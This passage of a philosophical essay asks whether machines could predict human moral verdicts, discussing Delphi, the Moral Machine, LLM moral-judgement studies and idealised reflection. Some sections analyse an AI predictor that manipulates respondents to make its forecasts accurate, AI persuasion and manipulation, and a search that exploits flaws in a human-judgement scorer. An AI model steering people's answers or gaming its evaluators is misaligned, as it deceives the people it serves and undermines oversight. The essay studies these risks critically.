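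Later systems argue far better than the chatbot in that experiment. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions with either a person or the model. When the model received a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were better than debating champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

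Neither study measured verdicts on philosophical cases, so we can only guess how far the results carry over. It seems reasonable to guess that they do for cases like Switch, where even the previous question can move the average verdict by more than half a standard deviation. Salvi's result is especially relevant because a verdict predictor also needs personal data. After 5,000 of the respondent's verdicts, it would have much better information about what persuades her than her age and education provide.

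A predictor can treat the advice as one more context variable, and its forecasts will be good if the clerk notes what the respondent read. But if the company that wrote the advice wants a certain answer, it can obtain thousands of verdicts for that answer, and a philosopher who consults the record may mistake them for independent evidence.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The predictor can also influence what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. For example, when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

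In their notation, θ stands for a predictor and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that predictor. Its performative risk is

average penalty of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary prediction, the choice of θ doesn't affect the data. Here θ appears twice, so one can lower the penalty either by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively *stable* if no other predictor would do better on the data it produces. They call it performatively *optimal* if no other predictor has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each predictor on the data that predictor produces.

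Suppose that the clerk shows the respondent the forecast before she answers a case she finds difficult. If the forecast is that she will probably permit the rescue, she permits it 80% of the time. If the forecast is that she will probably forbid it, she permits it 30% of the time. A forecast of 80% is then exactly right, and so is a forecast of 30%. Both are stable, and no further data from the clerk's own records would show either to be wrong. The first is optimal because answers that split 80 to 20 are easier to forecast, with a log loss of 0.72 bits each instead of 0.88.

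Putnam's contrarian respondent read the forecast and did the opposite, so no computable predictor could succeed. This respondent goes along with the forecast, which makes the predictor look good. The theorem that limits Solomonoff's total penalty still applies to her record, since it holds for every record. But it compares the predictor with its rivals on the verdicts she actually gave, and she might have given different ones if she had seen a different forecast.

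A predictor that can choose what people read before they answer has more room to improve. Here is an invented example, in which the respondent answers many cases of the same difficult kind:

| What she reads first | How often she says "permissible" | Best guess | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | Permissible | 60% |
| An argument for permitting | 75% | Permissible | 75% |
| An argument against permitting | 10% | Impermissible | 90% |

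A system that maximises accuracy will show her the argument against permitting the rescue. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, although it has learned nothing new about her values or about when a rescue is permissible. At least half of her answers now differ from those she would have given without the argument. If the argument for permitting had been more effective, the system would have used it to shift her answers the other way.

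Engineers who try several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best forecasts could select the version in the third row without intending to or looking at how it works. Solomonoff's predictor, as described so far, avoids the problem only because it outputs nothing but probabilities and the clerk keeps them in a drawer.

In an experiment, an effective precaution is to score a predictor only on people who have not seen its forecasts or anything it chose for them, and to have someone else choose and shuffle the questions. This would be hard to maintain for a system that millions of people use, because non-users will still talk to users and read what they write. After some years there might be no unaffected group left to compare with.

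### When the wording decides the answer

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why an AI may not be able to avoid such influence by simply asking us what we think, a remedy often suggested by people who worry about it. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay, works at the AI company Anthropic but is giving his own views. He imagines a highly capable AI that doesn't want to manipulate people and is unsure whether a certain way of dealing with them would count as manipulation. It considers asking them, but it can foresee that they will give answer A if it asks one way and answer B if it asks another. It has to choose some way of asking, and that choice determines the answer.

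The clerk is already in this position on a small scale. The clerk has read the 2015 study and knows that people will rate Switch at about 3.2 if it comes first and about 4.2 if it follows a case like Push. Letting the respondent pick the order doesn't solve the problem, because the clerk would have to explain the choice to her and could explain it in more than one way.

Carlsmith thinks we understand manipulation too poorly to give an AI clear rules about it. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. He suspects that people would, on reflection, care a great deal about the difference between manipulation and legitimate persuasion, and that systematic manipulation by AIs would be catastrophic. We also can't wait for AIs to help us understand manipulation, because any AI advanced enough to help would already be able to manipulate the people it was helping.

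He suggests several ways to make progress. Developers could train AIs on excellent human examples of philosophical reasoning, especially by people who have to decide in practice whether something is manipulative. They could have the best human judges evaluate the AIs' reasoning, and use other AIs to help those judges check work they couldn't check alone. Researchers could also study how AIs extend concepts to unfamiliar situations, and develop tools for inspecting both an AI's conclusions and how it reached them.

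Most of these depend on human judgment at some point, and Carlsmith admits that in philosophy, especially ethics, no later observation can show whether the judges were right. A reader of the essay objected that human evaluations don't seem safe when something far more capable than a human is optimising for them. The experiments on philosophers give some support to this objection. The best available judges would presumably include moral philosophers, and changing the wording from "saved" to "will die" raised the share of philosophers who favoured a gamble from 32% to 79%.

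Warning philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider might help, but when a commenter asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if experimenters did this, he didn't know. Part of the effect seems to come from people's wish to be consistent with their first answer, and a warning might strengthen that wish. He added that even if philosophers' answers became stable, they might have settled on the wrong ones.

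A more mechanical safeguard is to put each question in several ways and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. This would remove many of the answers about Switch and nearly all of the influence of a single piece of advice. It would also remove most of the hard cases, which are the ones philosophers want help with. Someone also has to decide which changes ought to make no difference. Almost everyone would include the order of the questions, and nobody would include the victim's consent, but people could disagree about a vivid description of the victim's last minutes. The test also protects the respondent only if the predictor doesn't choose the versions, because a system that can forecast her answer to a thousand wordings can find ten that look quite different and all lead her to the same verdict.

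## AI systems trained to predict human moral verdicts

Engineers have built working versions of the clerk's predictor. They collect people's verdicts on described cases, fit a program to most of them, and test it on the rest. Training usually minimises log loss, the penalty used earlier to score forecasts.

These systems are neural networks, not universal inductors. Solomonoff's method averages over every program and reweights them after each verdict, whereas a neural network is a single program with a fixed layout and many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the forecasts fit, and then it usually stops. No theorem limits the mistakes the network will make on new cases. The evidence that it works is its accuracy on held-out cases, which is a good guide to new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Most of these systems also pool the answers of thousands of people,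 so they forecast a typical verdict rather than a particular respondent's.

### Twelve million choices about a driverless car

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whether a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone should stay on course or swerve. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who also ran the trolley study in 42 countries, collected about 40 million of these decisions. The potential victims were of twenty kinds, including men, girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and some were crossing the road illegally.

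Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took about 12.5 million of these decisions, all with an empty car and pedestrians on both sides of the road. Their simple models give each character a value, add up the values on each side, and turn the totals L and R into a probability:

P(save the left side) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 for the left side gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The researchers fitted each model to 80% of the decisions and tested it on the remaining 20%. For comparison, they trained a neural network, which could use any pattern it found in the same descriptions.

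| Model | What it takes into account | Correct on held-out decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | How many characters are on each side | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One value for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate value for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| Expanded | Also whether the car must swerve and who is crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Expanded, with six contrasts | Also whether the choice is, for example, human against animal | 77.1% |
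| Neural network | Any pattern in the description | 77.4% |

The network's score is a rough estimate of how well anyone could predict these decisions from the descriptions. Much of the remaining 23% presumably comes from players disagreeing with one another.

To build the fifth model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the network did much better than the fourth, the Expanded model. In one of them, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car has to swerve to spare the woman. Of the players who saw this dilemma, 78% saved her. The network predicted 80%, but the Expanded model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for the illegal crossing and the swerve outweighed the extra value it gave a human over a cat. Players apparently cared much less about illegal crossing and swerving when choosing between a human and an animal. The same was true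 when the two sides differed only in age. Agrawal and colleagues turned these patterns into principles and added four similar ones, for contrasts such as male against female. The resulting model closed most of the gap with the network.

This is the clearest example so far of how to get from predictions to stated principles. The network only showed where the existing principles failed. People then examined the failures and recognised what they had in common. That was probably easier than usual, because the game's designers had built the dilemmas around the six contrasts, though they hadn't told the players. If a network learned from cases in ordinary prose, its advantage might be spread over thousands of small exceptions that nobody could name. The list of principles was also unfinished. Players favoured humans much less when all the humans were criminals, so the next version would need a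 clause for that. Adding clauses is how theories become overfitted, but here each new clause has to improve the forecasts on held-out decisions.

A universal inductor might still choose the network. The fifth model has about 28 adjustable numbers and the network about 3,500. If each number takes 10 bits, the network is nearly 35,000 bits longer, but over 12.5 million decisions that is less than 0.003 bits per decision, so even a tiny improvement in the forecasts would outweigh the extra length. Someone who wanted principles to discuss and apply would prefer the fifth model.

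The table also shows why accuracy is a poor test of whether principles are correct. The largest improvement, from 63.0% to 73.2%, comes from letting the model value some humans above others (and some animals above others). The resulting model is called Utilitarian, but most utilitarians would not accept it. They might save the young, who have more years ahead of them, but they would hardly favor people of high status over people of low status, or the fit over the fat, which the game also compares. The model that counts all humans equally predicts players' choices much less accurately. This is a reason to reject it as psychology, but it would count against the model as ethics only if the players' preferences were right.

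### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action and got back a verdict such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They started from a language model with 11 billion parameters, which some of them had already helped train on common-sense questions. They then trained it for about three days on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgments that they had assembled from existing datasets.

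The judgments came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online, and many of the situations came from the discussion site Reddit. The total includes judgments that were not separate human verdicts. For instance, software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and added disagreement with the second statement as another judgment.

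Delphi's best-known score is 92.8%, the share of its written answers on held-out cases that a majority of three crowdworkers found plausible. This is a fairly generous test. When Delphi had to sort held-out actions into good, bad and up to the individual, it matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always giving the most common label. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with thirty on a roughly comparable overall measure.

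A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the Norm Bank, or fewer than 2,000 judgments. This suggests that everyday moral verdicts are highly regular, and that a model can learn most of the regularities from ordinary text before it trains on any verdicts.

But small changes in wording could have strange effects:

- Practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30.
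- Torturing a cat "in secret" was cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" was okay.
- Killing a cute bear was wrong, but killing an ugly one was not.
- Performing genocide was wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives another example, in which Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also soon got racist and sexist answers from Delphi, and within days its makers added a disclaimer to the site.

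Errors like these hardly affect accuracy on held-out cases, because the Norm Bank contains very few cases that produce them. This would especially worry philosophers, because they mostly ask about unusual cases and often learn from changing one detail at a time.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a step towards carrying out Rawls's 1951 procedure, which they say was impractical with the technology of his day. Delphi looks for patterns in many people's judgments, as Rawls proposed. But it doesn't produce any principles, and most of the Norm Bank would fail his conditions for a considered judgment, since it consists largely of quick reactions to descriptions a line or two long. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls later let principles correct judgments, and that Delphi doesn't do this.

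### Reporting a verdict and giving one

Delphi's makers also insist that it is descriptive. It is supposed to capture facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", not to tell anyone that abandoning babies is bad. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, replied that a system which outputs moral judgments is prescriptive whatever its makers intend. At best, they argued, it can imitate one population at one time. The Norm Bank also mixes ethics with other things. Drinking soy milk is unwise for someone with a soy allergy but not immoral, yet Delphi answered both kinds of question with "it's bad".

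In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison fits what they intended better than what they built. A survey reports what share of people in a country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi's output was "it's wrong", with no mention of who thought so. If it had output "about 80% of these crowdworkers would call this wrong", it would have been much more like a survey. Some people would still have treated the figure as advice, but they would have known that it described crowdworkers' opinions.

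The two sides also disagreed about averaging moral verdicts. At a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argued that this doesn't support averaging moral verdicts, because an ox has one weight that anyone can check and morality has nothing comparable. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and a system that averages opinions could adopt it. Jiang and colleagues suggested that a moral realist could hold that averaging moral judgments might bring us closer to the truth, as averaging many guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar.

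Averaging many people's moral verdicts would approximate the truth if their errors were mostly noise, but it doesn't correct a bias that most people share. For example, averaging a million ancient Athenians' verdicts on slavery would not have helped much. Even a moral realist should therefore doubt that the average verdict is close to the truth.

Talat and colleagues raised a further objection, that a model built from conflicting judgments will contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answered that philosophers always begin with conflicting judgments and then work towards consistent principles. This is correct, but Delphi doesn't do that second part, and combining verdicts can produce contradictions that none of the judges is guilty of. Suppose that three people answer three questions about complimenting a friend's terrible haircut:

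| | Is lying always wrong? | Would the compliment be a lie? | Would it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers in the bottom row are inconsistent, even though each person's answers are consistent. A system that predicted all three majority answers would be 100% accurate, but its moral verdicts would be jointly inconsistent. Even if each person's considered view has some authority, it isn't obvious that the majority answers have any.

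Talat and colleagues concluded that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy", because moral views improve through debate, and nobody can argue with a score or hold it responsible. This objection is stronger against using forecasts to make decisions than against the philosophical proposal, in which people can dispute a forecast like any other evidence.

### The 2025 version

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published four years later, compared Delphi with newer models. GPT-4 scored 79.5% when given no examples, well below Delphi's 92.8%. But Delphi, unlike GPT-4, had trained on the same collection the test cases came from, including its particular labels.

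Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the resulting statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. When "have" was changed to "should have", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the rejections may have correctly predicted people's verdicts, since many people would say that the poor don't in fact enjoy their rights. Jiang and colleagues counted every rejection as an error because they assumed that everyone has these rights. They took that assumption from the Declaration rather than from the verdicts, so even a project meant to be descriptive needed an outside standard to identify its faults. Further training on 200,000 corrected answers reduced the rejection rate for the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

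They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a case into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and adds the verdicts that follow from the rules. It then looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid correctly classified genocide for the greater good as wrong. It was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on provocative questions from the public website, but 2.0% less accurate at predicting the ordinary verdicts in the Norm Bank. The paper concludes that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide everyday moral decisions.

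### How impressive is a correlation of 0.99?

Researchers now mostly test general language models rather than models trained specifically to predict moral verdicts. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. Some psychologists wondered whether such models could replace human participants.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in each of 30 of those scenarios to alter its meaning greatly. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, which was trained on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments.

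| What Person X did | People's average | GPT-4o mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Set traps to kill rats | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | +3.8 |

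The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. Changing the words shifted people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4. Centaur's ratings shifted by about 1.3 points, but often not in the scenarios where people's did. Its correlation with people's ratings on the altered scenarios was 0.61, no better than that of the model it was built from.

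The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. In the original scenarios, people's average ratings fell between 2.4 and 3.4 for every good act and between −2.0 and −3.5 for every bad one. A program that rated every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would correlate with those averages at 0.99. The correlations therefore show that the models could tell good acts from bad ones in easy cases, but not that they could tell how good or bad people thought each act was. Only the altered scenarios contained many acts that people found hard to rate.

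Schröder and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included the original scenarios, which had appeared in published psychology studies, or similar text. They infer this from the results and did not search the data. A model that had never encountered the scenarios could make the same mistakes if it responded mainly to words like "traps" and "prisoners". Delphi's test has a related weakness, because many of its held-out cases began as public Reddit posts, which its underlying model may have been trained on. A better test would use cases written after a model's training ends, with verdicts collected later still.

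The models that Schröder and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, except Centaur, which is built on one of the others. More recent models are much better at picking up details in a text, and their answers would probably reflect that the elder only wanted a shave. They still need testing on unfamiliar cases if they are used as forecasters, but the 30 altered scenarios are now public and may be in their training data.

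The experiment also asked the models how ethical each act was, not how people would rate it. Developers train chatbots to give answers they approve of, so a model's own verdict can differ from its best forecast of people's verdicts. This may help explain a result in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), which used questions based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, such as care and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a representative sample of people, and the more capable models differed more. If a clerk wants forecasts, the instructions should ask the model to predict how people would judge each act.

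### Averages, individuals and countries

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models predicted people's average ratings on ordinary social norms with smaller errors than nearly every individual human. Someone who knows a norm perfectly well may still give a rating that differs from the average because of her own upbringing, so the result doesn't mean that a model understands the norm better than the people who live by it.

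Averages also hide disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that larger models share people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine but exaggerate them. Where people are divided, a model chooses the same side almost every time. Log loss reveals this exaggeration, but accuracy doesn't. Suppose that 80% of people would spare the pedestrian on the left. Forecasts of 80% and 99% both pick the right side 80% of the time, but the first has a log loss of 0.72 bits per answer and the second 1.34, which is worse than the 1 bit for always forecasting 50%. For a philosopher, the difference between a verdict that nearly everyone shares and one that a fifth of people reject may be the most useful information in the record.

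Models do worse when the verdict depends on context. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), they judged six kinds of action in varying circumstances, with three possible answers. On average, they matched people's judgments only about 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The study recommends grouping circumstances that affect people's judgments in similar ways and having a language model describe what each group has in common. As with the work on the Moral Machine, people can then read and question the pattern found in the verdicts.

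Models differ greatly in how well they match moral opinion across countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with answers to the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. One of Google's Gemma models agreed well with local opinion in many countries. Some large versions of Meta's Llama had near-zero or negative correlations, so size alone didn't ensure agreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a model's agreement with people depends on the language of the question. A philosopher who gets the same verdict from a model for Brazil and Japan would therefore need to check whether people in the two countries agree or the model fails to distinguish them.

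Models also respond to details that should make no difference. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that changing only the gender or pronouns in a sentence affected whether models classified it as fair, in all six model families tested. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that several open models gave lower moral ratings to sentences with worse grammar, although people's ratings of the same sentences were almost unrelated to grammar. The study did not find this effect in closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private.

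A model can also predict a verdict without predicting the thinking behind it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people judged the character and motives of an employee who either kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it inside the organisation, to an outside body or to the public. Among 742 people who read about the case second-hand, those who read that he went public rated his character lower than those who read that he reported internally (2.8 against 4.1), and they more often suspected him of competing with others (3.7 against 2.1). Five language models broadly reproduced some of the moral judgments but not the motives people attributed to him. A model can get the order of the verdicts right fairly easily when there are only four conditions to compare.

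This matters for anyone who hopes to extract principles from a predictor. Suppose people think less of the employee who goes public because they suspect his motives, while a model's forecast depends only on whether he went public. The model's forecasts will match people's verdicts in all four conditions. But if a new case makes clear that he had nothing to gain, people may change their verdict, and the model's forecast will stay the same. A philosopher who took her principle from the model would write down a rule against going public, which the people in the study may never have held.

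## Predicting what people would conclude after reflection

People often take back a verdict once they notice what influenced it. For example, a philosopher who sees that "saved" and "will die" described the same outcomes may want to answer again. A predictor trained on first answers has to predict such mistakes too. The clerk could instead ask it for the respondent's idealised verdict, the one she would reach with better information and more reflection.

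Predicting what people would conclude after reflection could repair several faults in ordinary verdicts. The order of the cases should matter less to someone who has considered them in every order, and someone who finds that two of her verdicts conflict will presumably give one up. The forecast would also be more useful to a philosopher. Few people would defer to a respondent's current opinion of Transplant, but more might defer to what she would think after correcting her mistakes. But someone has to specify what counts as better information and reflection.

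### Specifying the reflection

The best-known definition in moral philosophy is Roderick Firth's, from 1952. On his analysis, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. She is impartial, unswayed by emotions about particular people, consistent in her reactions, and otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral knowledge off the list because it would have made the definition circular. In Transplant, she would imagine the visitor's terror as clearly as the relief of the five patients. If some ideal observers approved of taking the organs and others disapproved, the act would be neither right nor wrong on this definition.

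In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured longer together. It would act on these wishes only where they largely agree, and it would also take into account people's wishes about how to do the extrapolating. The definition starts from the actual population, so it could give a different answer for a different population.

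Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to make a definition of this kind mathematically exact. The basic idea, as Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it, is to define the value of a possible world as how good I would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises Christiano's version, which mathematically models a single human brain and specifies an environment in which it will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The goal is then whatever utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is) the brain comes up with. Like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", this function is easy to define but extremely hard to calculate.

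In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* describes a later project that also defines an AI's goal in fully technical terms, but assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

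### Forecasting an end point nobody has seen

Nobody can use held-out cases to test forecasts of idealised verdicts, because we have no verdicts from ideal observers or from people who have reflected for centuries. The predictor has to extrapolate from partial reflection.

Suppose the respondent goes through the 100 cases three times and permits 30 of the rescues after a minute's thought about each, 40 after an hour's and 45 after a week's. Here are two invented patterns that fit her answers exactly:

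| Time to think | Rescues permitted if she levels off | Rescues permitted if she turns back |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | 30 | 30 |
| An hour | 40 | 40 |
| A week | 45 | 45 |
| A year | 47.5 | 45 |
| Ten years | 48.8 | 40 |
| A century | 49.4 | 30 |

In the middle column, each change is half as large as the one before. In the right-hand column, each change is five cases lower than the one before, so she eventually returns to her first opinion. A predictor might give more weight to one pattern because its program is shorter, but that difference comes from the starting weights and not from her. Even after a full year of data, the patterns would differ by only two or three verdicts, which ordinary inconsistency could easily hide.

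The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post suggests that if moral truths consist in facts about our attitudes, AIs could discover them more easily, because we can verify what we would care about in other circumstances. We can verify what someone would care about after a week's reflection, at least if we can agree on how they should spend the week, but we can't do so for a century's reflection, and it is the long reflections that are supposed to have authority.

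### Fifteen seconds, then four minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to forecast slow judgments from fast ones. They asked volunteers two kinds of question. Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, called for a rough calculation. Politifact questions asked whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and volunteers could look for evidence online. For each question, volunteers gave a probability, which they could change as more time passed.

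Participants had 15 seconds to give a fast answer to a Fermi question, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. The periods for Politifact were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgments from 594.

Slow judgments take a lot of time to collect, so the project tested whether algorithms could predict them from a few slow judgments and many fast ones. In the hardest version of the test, the training data included the slow judgment for only 3% of the person-question pairs. The table shows the average squared difference between the forecast and the person's actual slow judgment. For example, a forecast of 50% for someone who answers 90% scores 0.16.

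| Method | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, 3% of them | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network with a profile of each person and question | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Standard method for recommending films | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Trend in everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
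| Knows the truth, assumes everyone finds it | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Knows the truth, forecasts people's usual answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With only 3% of the slow judgments, the best method kept about two thirds of its improvement over always forecasting 50%. This looks encouraging for predicting what people would conclude after a year's reflection from many quick answers and a few slow ones, but people's fast and slow judgments were more alike than Evans and colleagues had hoped, so the test was easier than it should have been. They recommended tasks that need more thought, where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly.

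The algorithms also had trouble telling people apart. The median volunteer answered only five questions of each kind, and on the Fermi questions the best two thirds of volunteers may all have been equally skilled. The most serious problem for philosophers is that the algorithms had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind to learn from, so they could make little use of the wording. The method that follows the trend in everyone's answers ignores both the wording and who is answering. It can't make forecasts for questions that nobody has answered, which are the ones a philosopher would most want forecasts for. Current language models would presumably handle the wording much better.

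A forecaster that knew the truth and expected everyone to find it did far worse than one that always forecast 50%, because people were often still unsure or wrong after several minutes' work. A good forecast of reflection has to include the errors that remain, so predicting what someone would think after four minutes is very different from predicting what is true. The two might converge after much longer reflection, but this experiment can't show that.

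Both tasks had answers to check against, which most philosophical questions lack. The researchers also tried asking scientists how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, a task closer to philosophy in this respect, but they didn't get enough data. Ought ran the project with Oxford researchers and, according to its *Predicting Slow Judgments*, hoped to train fast systems to predict the results of longer and better-assisted human deliberation, and to repeat this in stages. Ought has since discontinued the app that collected the data.

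There seems to be no direct follow-up that uses philosophical cases. The closest work is *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), a study of language models that builds on experiments in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait before answering relied more on the rule's literal wording. One explanation is that the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. If so, even more time should change their answers little, and extrapolating from the early trend would overestimate the change.

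Developers can also set how much reasoning some models do before answering, so researchers could fairly easily repeat the 2018 experiment on a model. They would use the verdicts it gives after little reasoning to predict the ones it gives after more, though the results might not apply to people.

### A machine that can always change its answer

Wei Dai thinks the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of slow judgments. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what we do with questions we have no established method for answering. Machine-learning systems tend to extrapolate more or less at random when a case is unlike their training data, but people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and start to reason about it, as when they ask whether insects matter morally. This kind of reasoning may work on any problem, but it is painfully slow.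 Someone may always be able to find a good reply to a philosophical argument, however many rounds have passed, while a mathematical dispute can end with a proof.

He compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a concept from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary computer program, which prints its answer and stops, a General Turing Machine can edit what it has already printed. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final answer is right, even if it never stops running.

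Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. To find out whether a program ever stops, it prints "never stops", runs the program step by step, and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. Its final answer is always correct, but anyone who sees "never stops" can't tell whether that answer is final. Philosophers may likewise keep revising their views as new arguments appear and never know when they have reached the right ones.

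If this machine were our only way to solve important problems, we would try to learn how it works and build more. If we couldn't, we might protect the one we have. For philosophy, that would mean stopping technological progress, or having AIs take their goals from simulated people who live somewhere safe. Another option is to train a machine-learning system to imitate the machine's visible behaviour. Wei Dai saw two obstacles. The machine may have internal states we can't observe, and we can't know that the imitation will reach the same answers unless we already understand how the machine works.

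He made this more concrete by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- People *propose* new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- They *evaluate* the ones they have.
- What they have considered *updates a hidden state*, which changes what they propose and how they evaluate it.

Imitating the evaluation might not be too hard. Engineers could train a model to score arguments as philosophers do, then search for the arguments with the highest scores. But this omits the other two parts, and Wei Dai didn't see how anyone could be confident of avoiding an eventual disaster. A powerful search might find an argument that exploits a weakness in the scorer. The scorer would also keep applying today's standards, even though philosophers change theirs as they learn.

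Proposing is hard to imitate because there are so few examples of it. A commenter on the post pointed out that philosophers had accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief for about 2,300 years before Gettier thought of his counterexamples. A system can learn to assess such counterexamples from the thousands of pages written since, but those pages contain only one example of someone first thinking of them. The hidden state is hard to imitate because it isn't in the record. After she has read about Transplant for years, the same argument may seem much weaker to the respondent, and the clerk can infer what changed only from the respondent's verdicts.

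A universal inductor seems to have less trouble with the respondent's hidden internal states than with scarce data. The Solomonoff mixture includes programs whose own internal states track something like her changing standards. These programs gain weight if they forecast her verdicts well, even though nobody observes the states directly. Sufficiently detailed brain recordings might speed this up. Scarce data are the more basic obstacle because two programs can agree on everything philosophers have written so far but disagree about what philosophers will think of next.

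Another commenter suggested that researchers could gain confidence by building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against held-out human reasoning and against each other. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, and also agreed with people reasoning in protected conditions, we could choose actions that most of the models approved. Their answers could differ, as long as each model judged the others' answers acceptable.

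Wei Dai replied that this could easily miss an error, because the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that we haven't yet discovered and so wouldn't know to test. He would rather understand philosophy as well as we now understand mathematics or science, or put the best researchers and philosophers in a safe environment with no time pressure and let them decide what to delegate. He thought relying on the models was much riskier than either.

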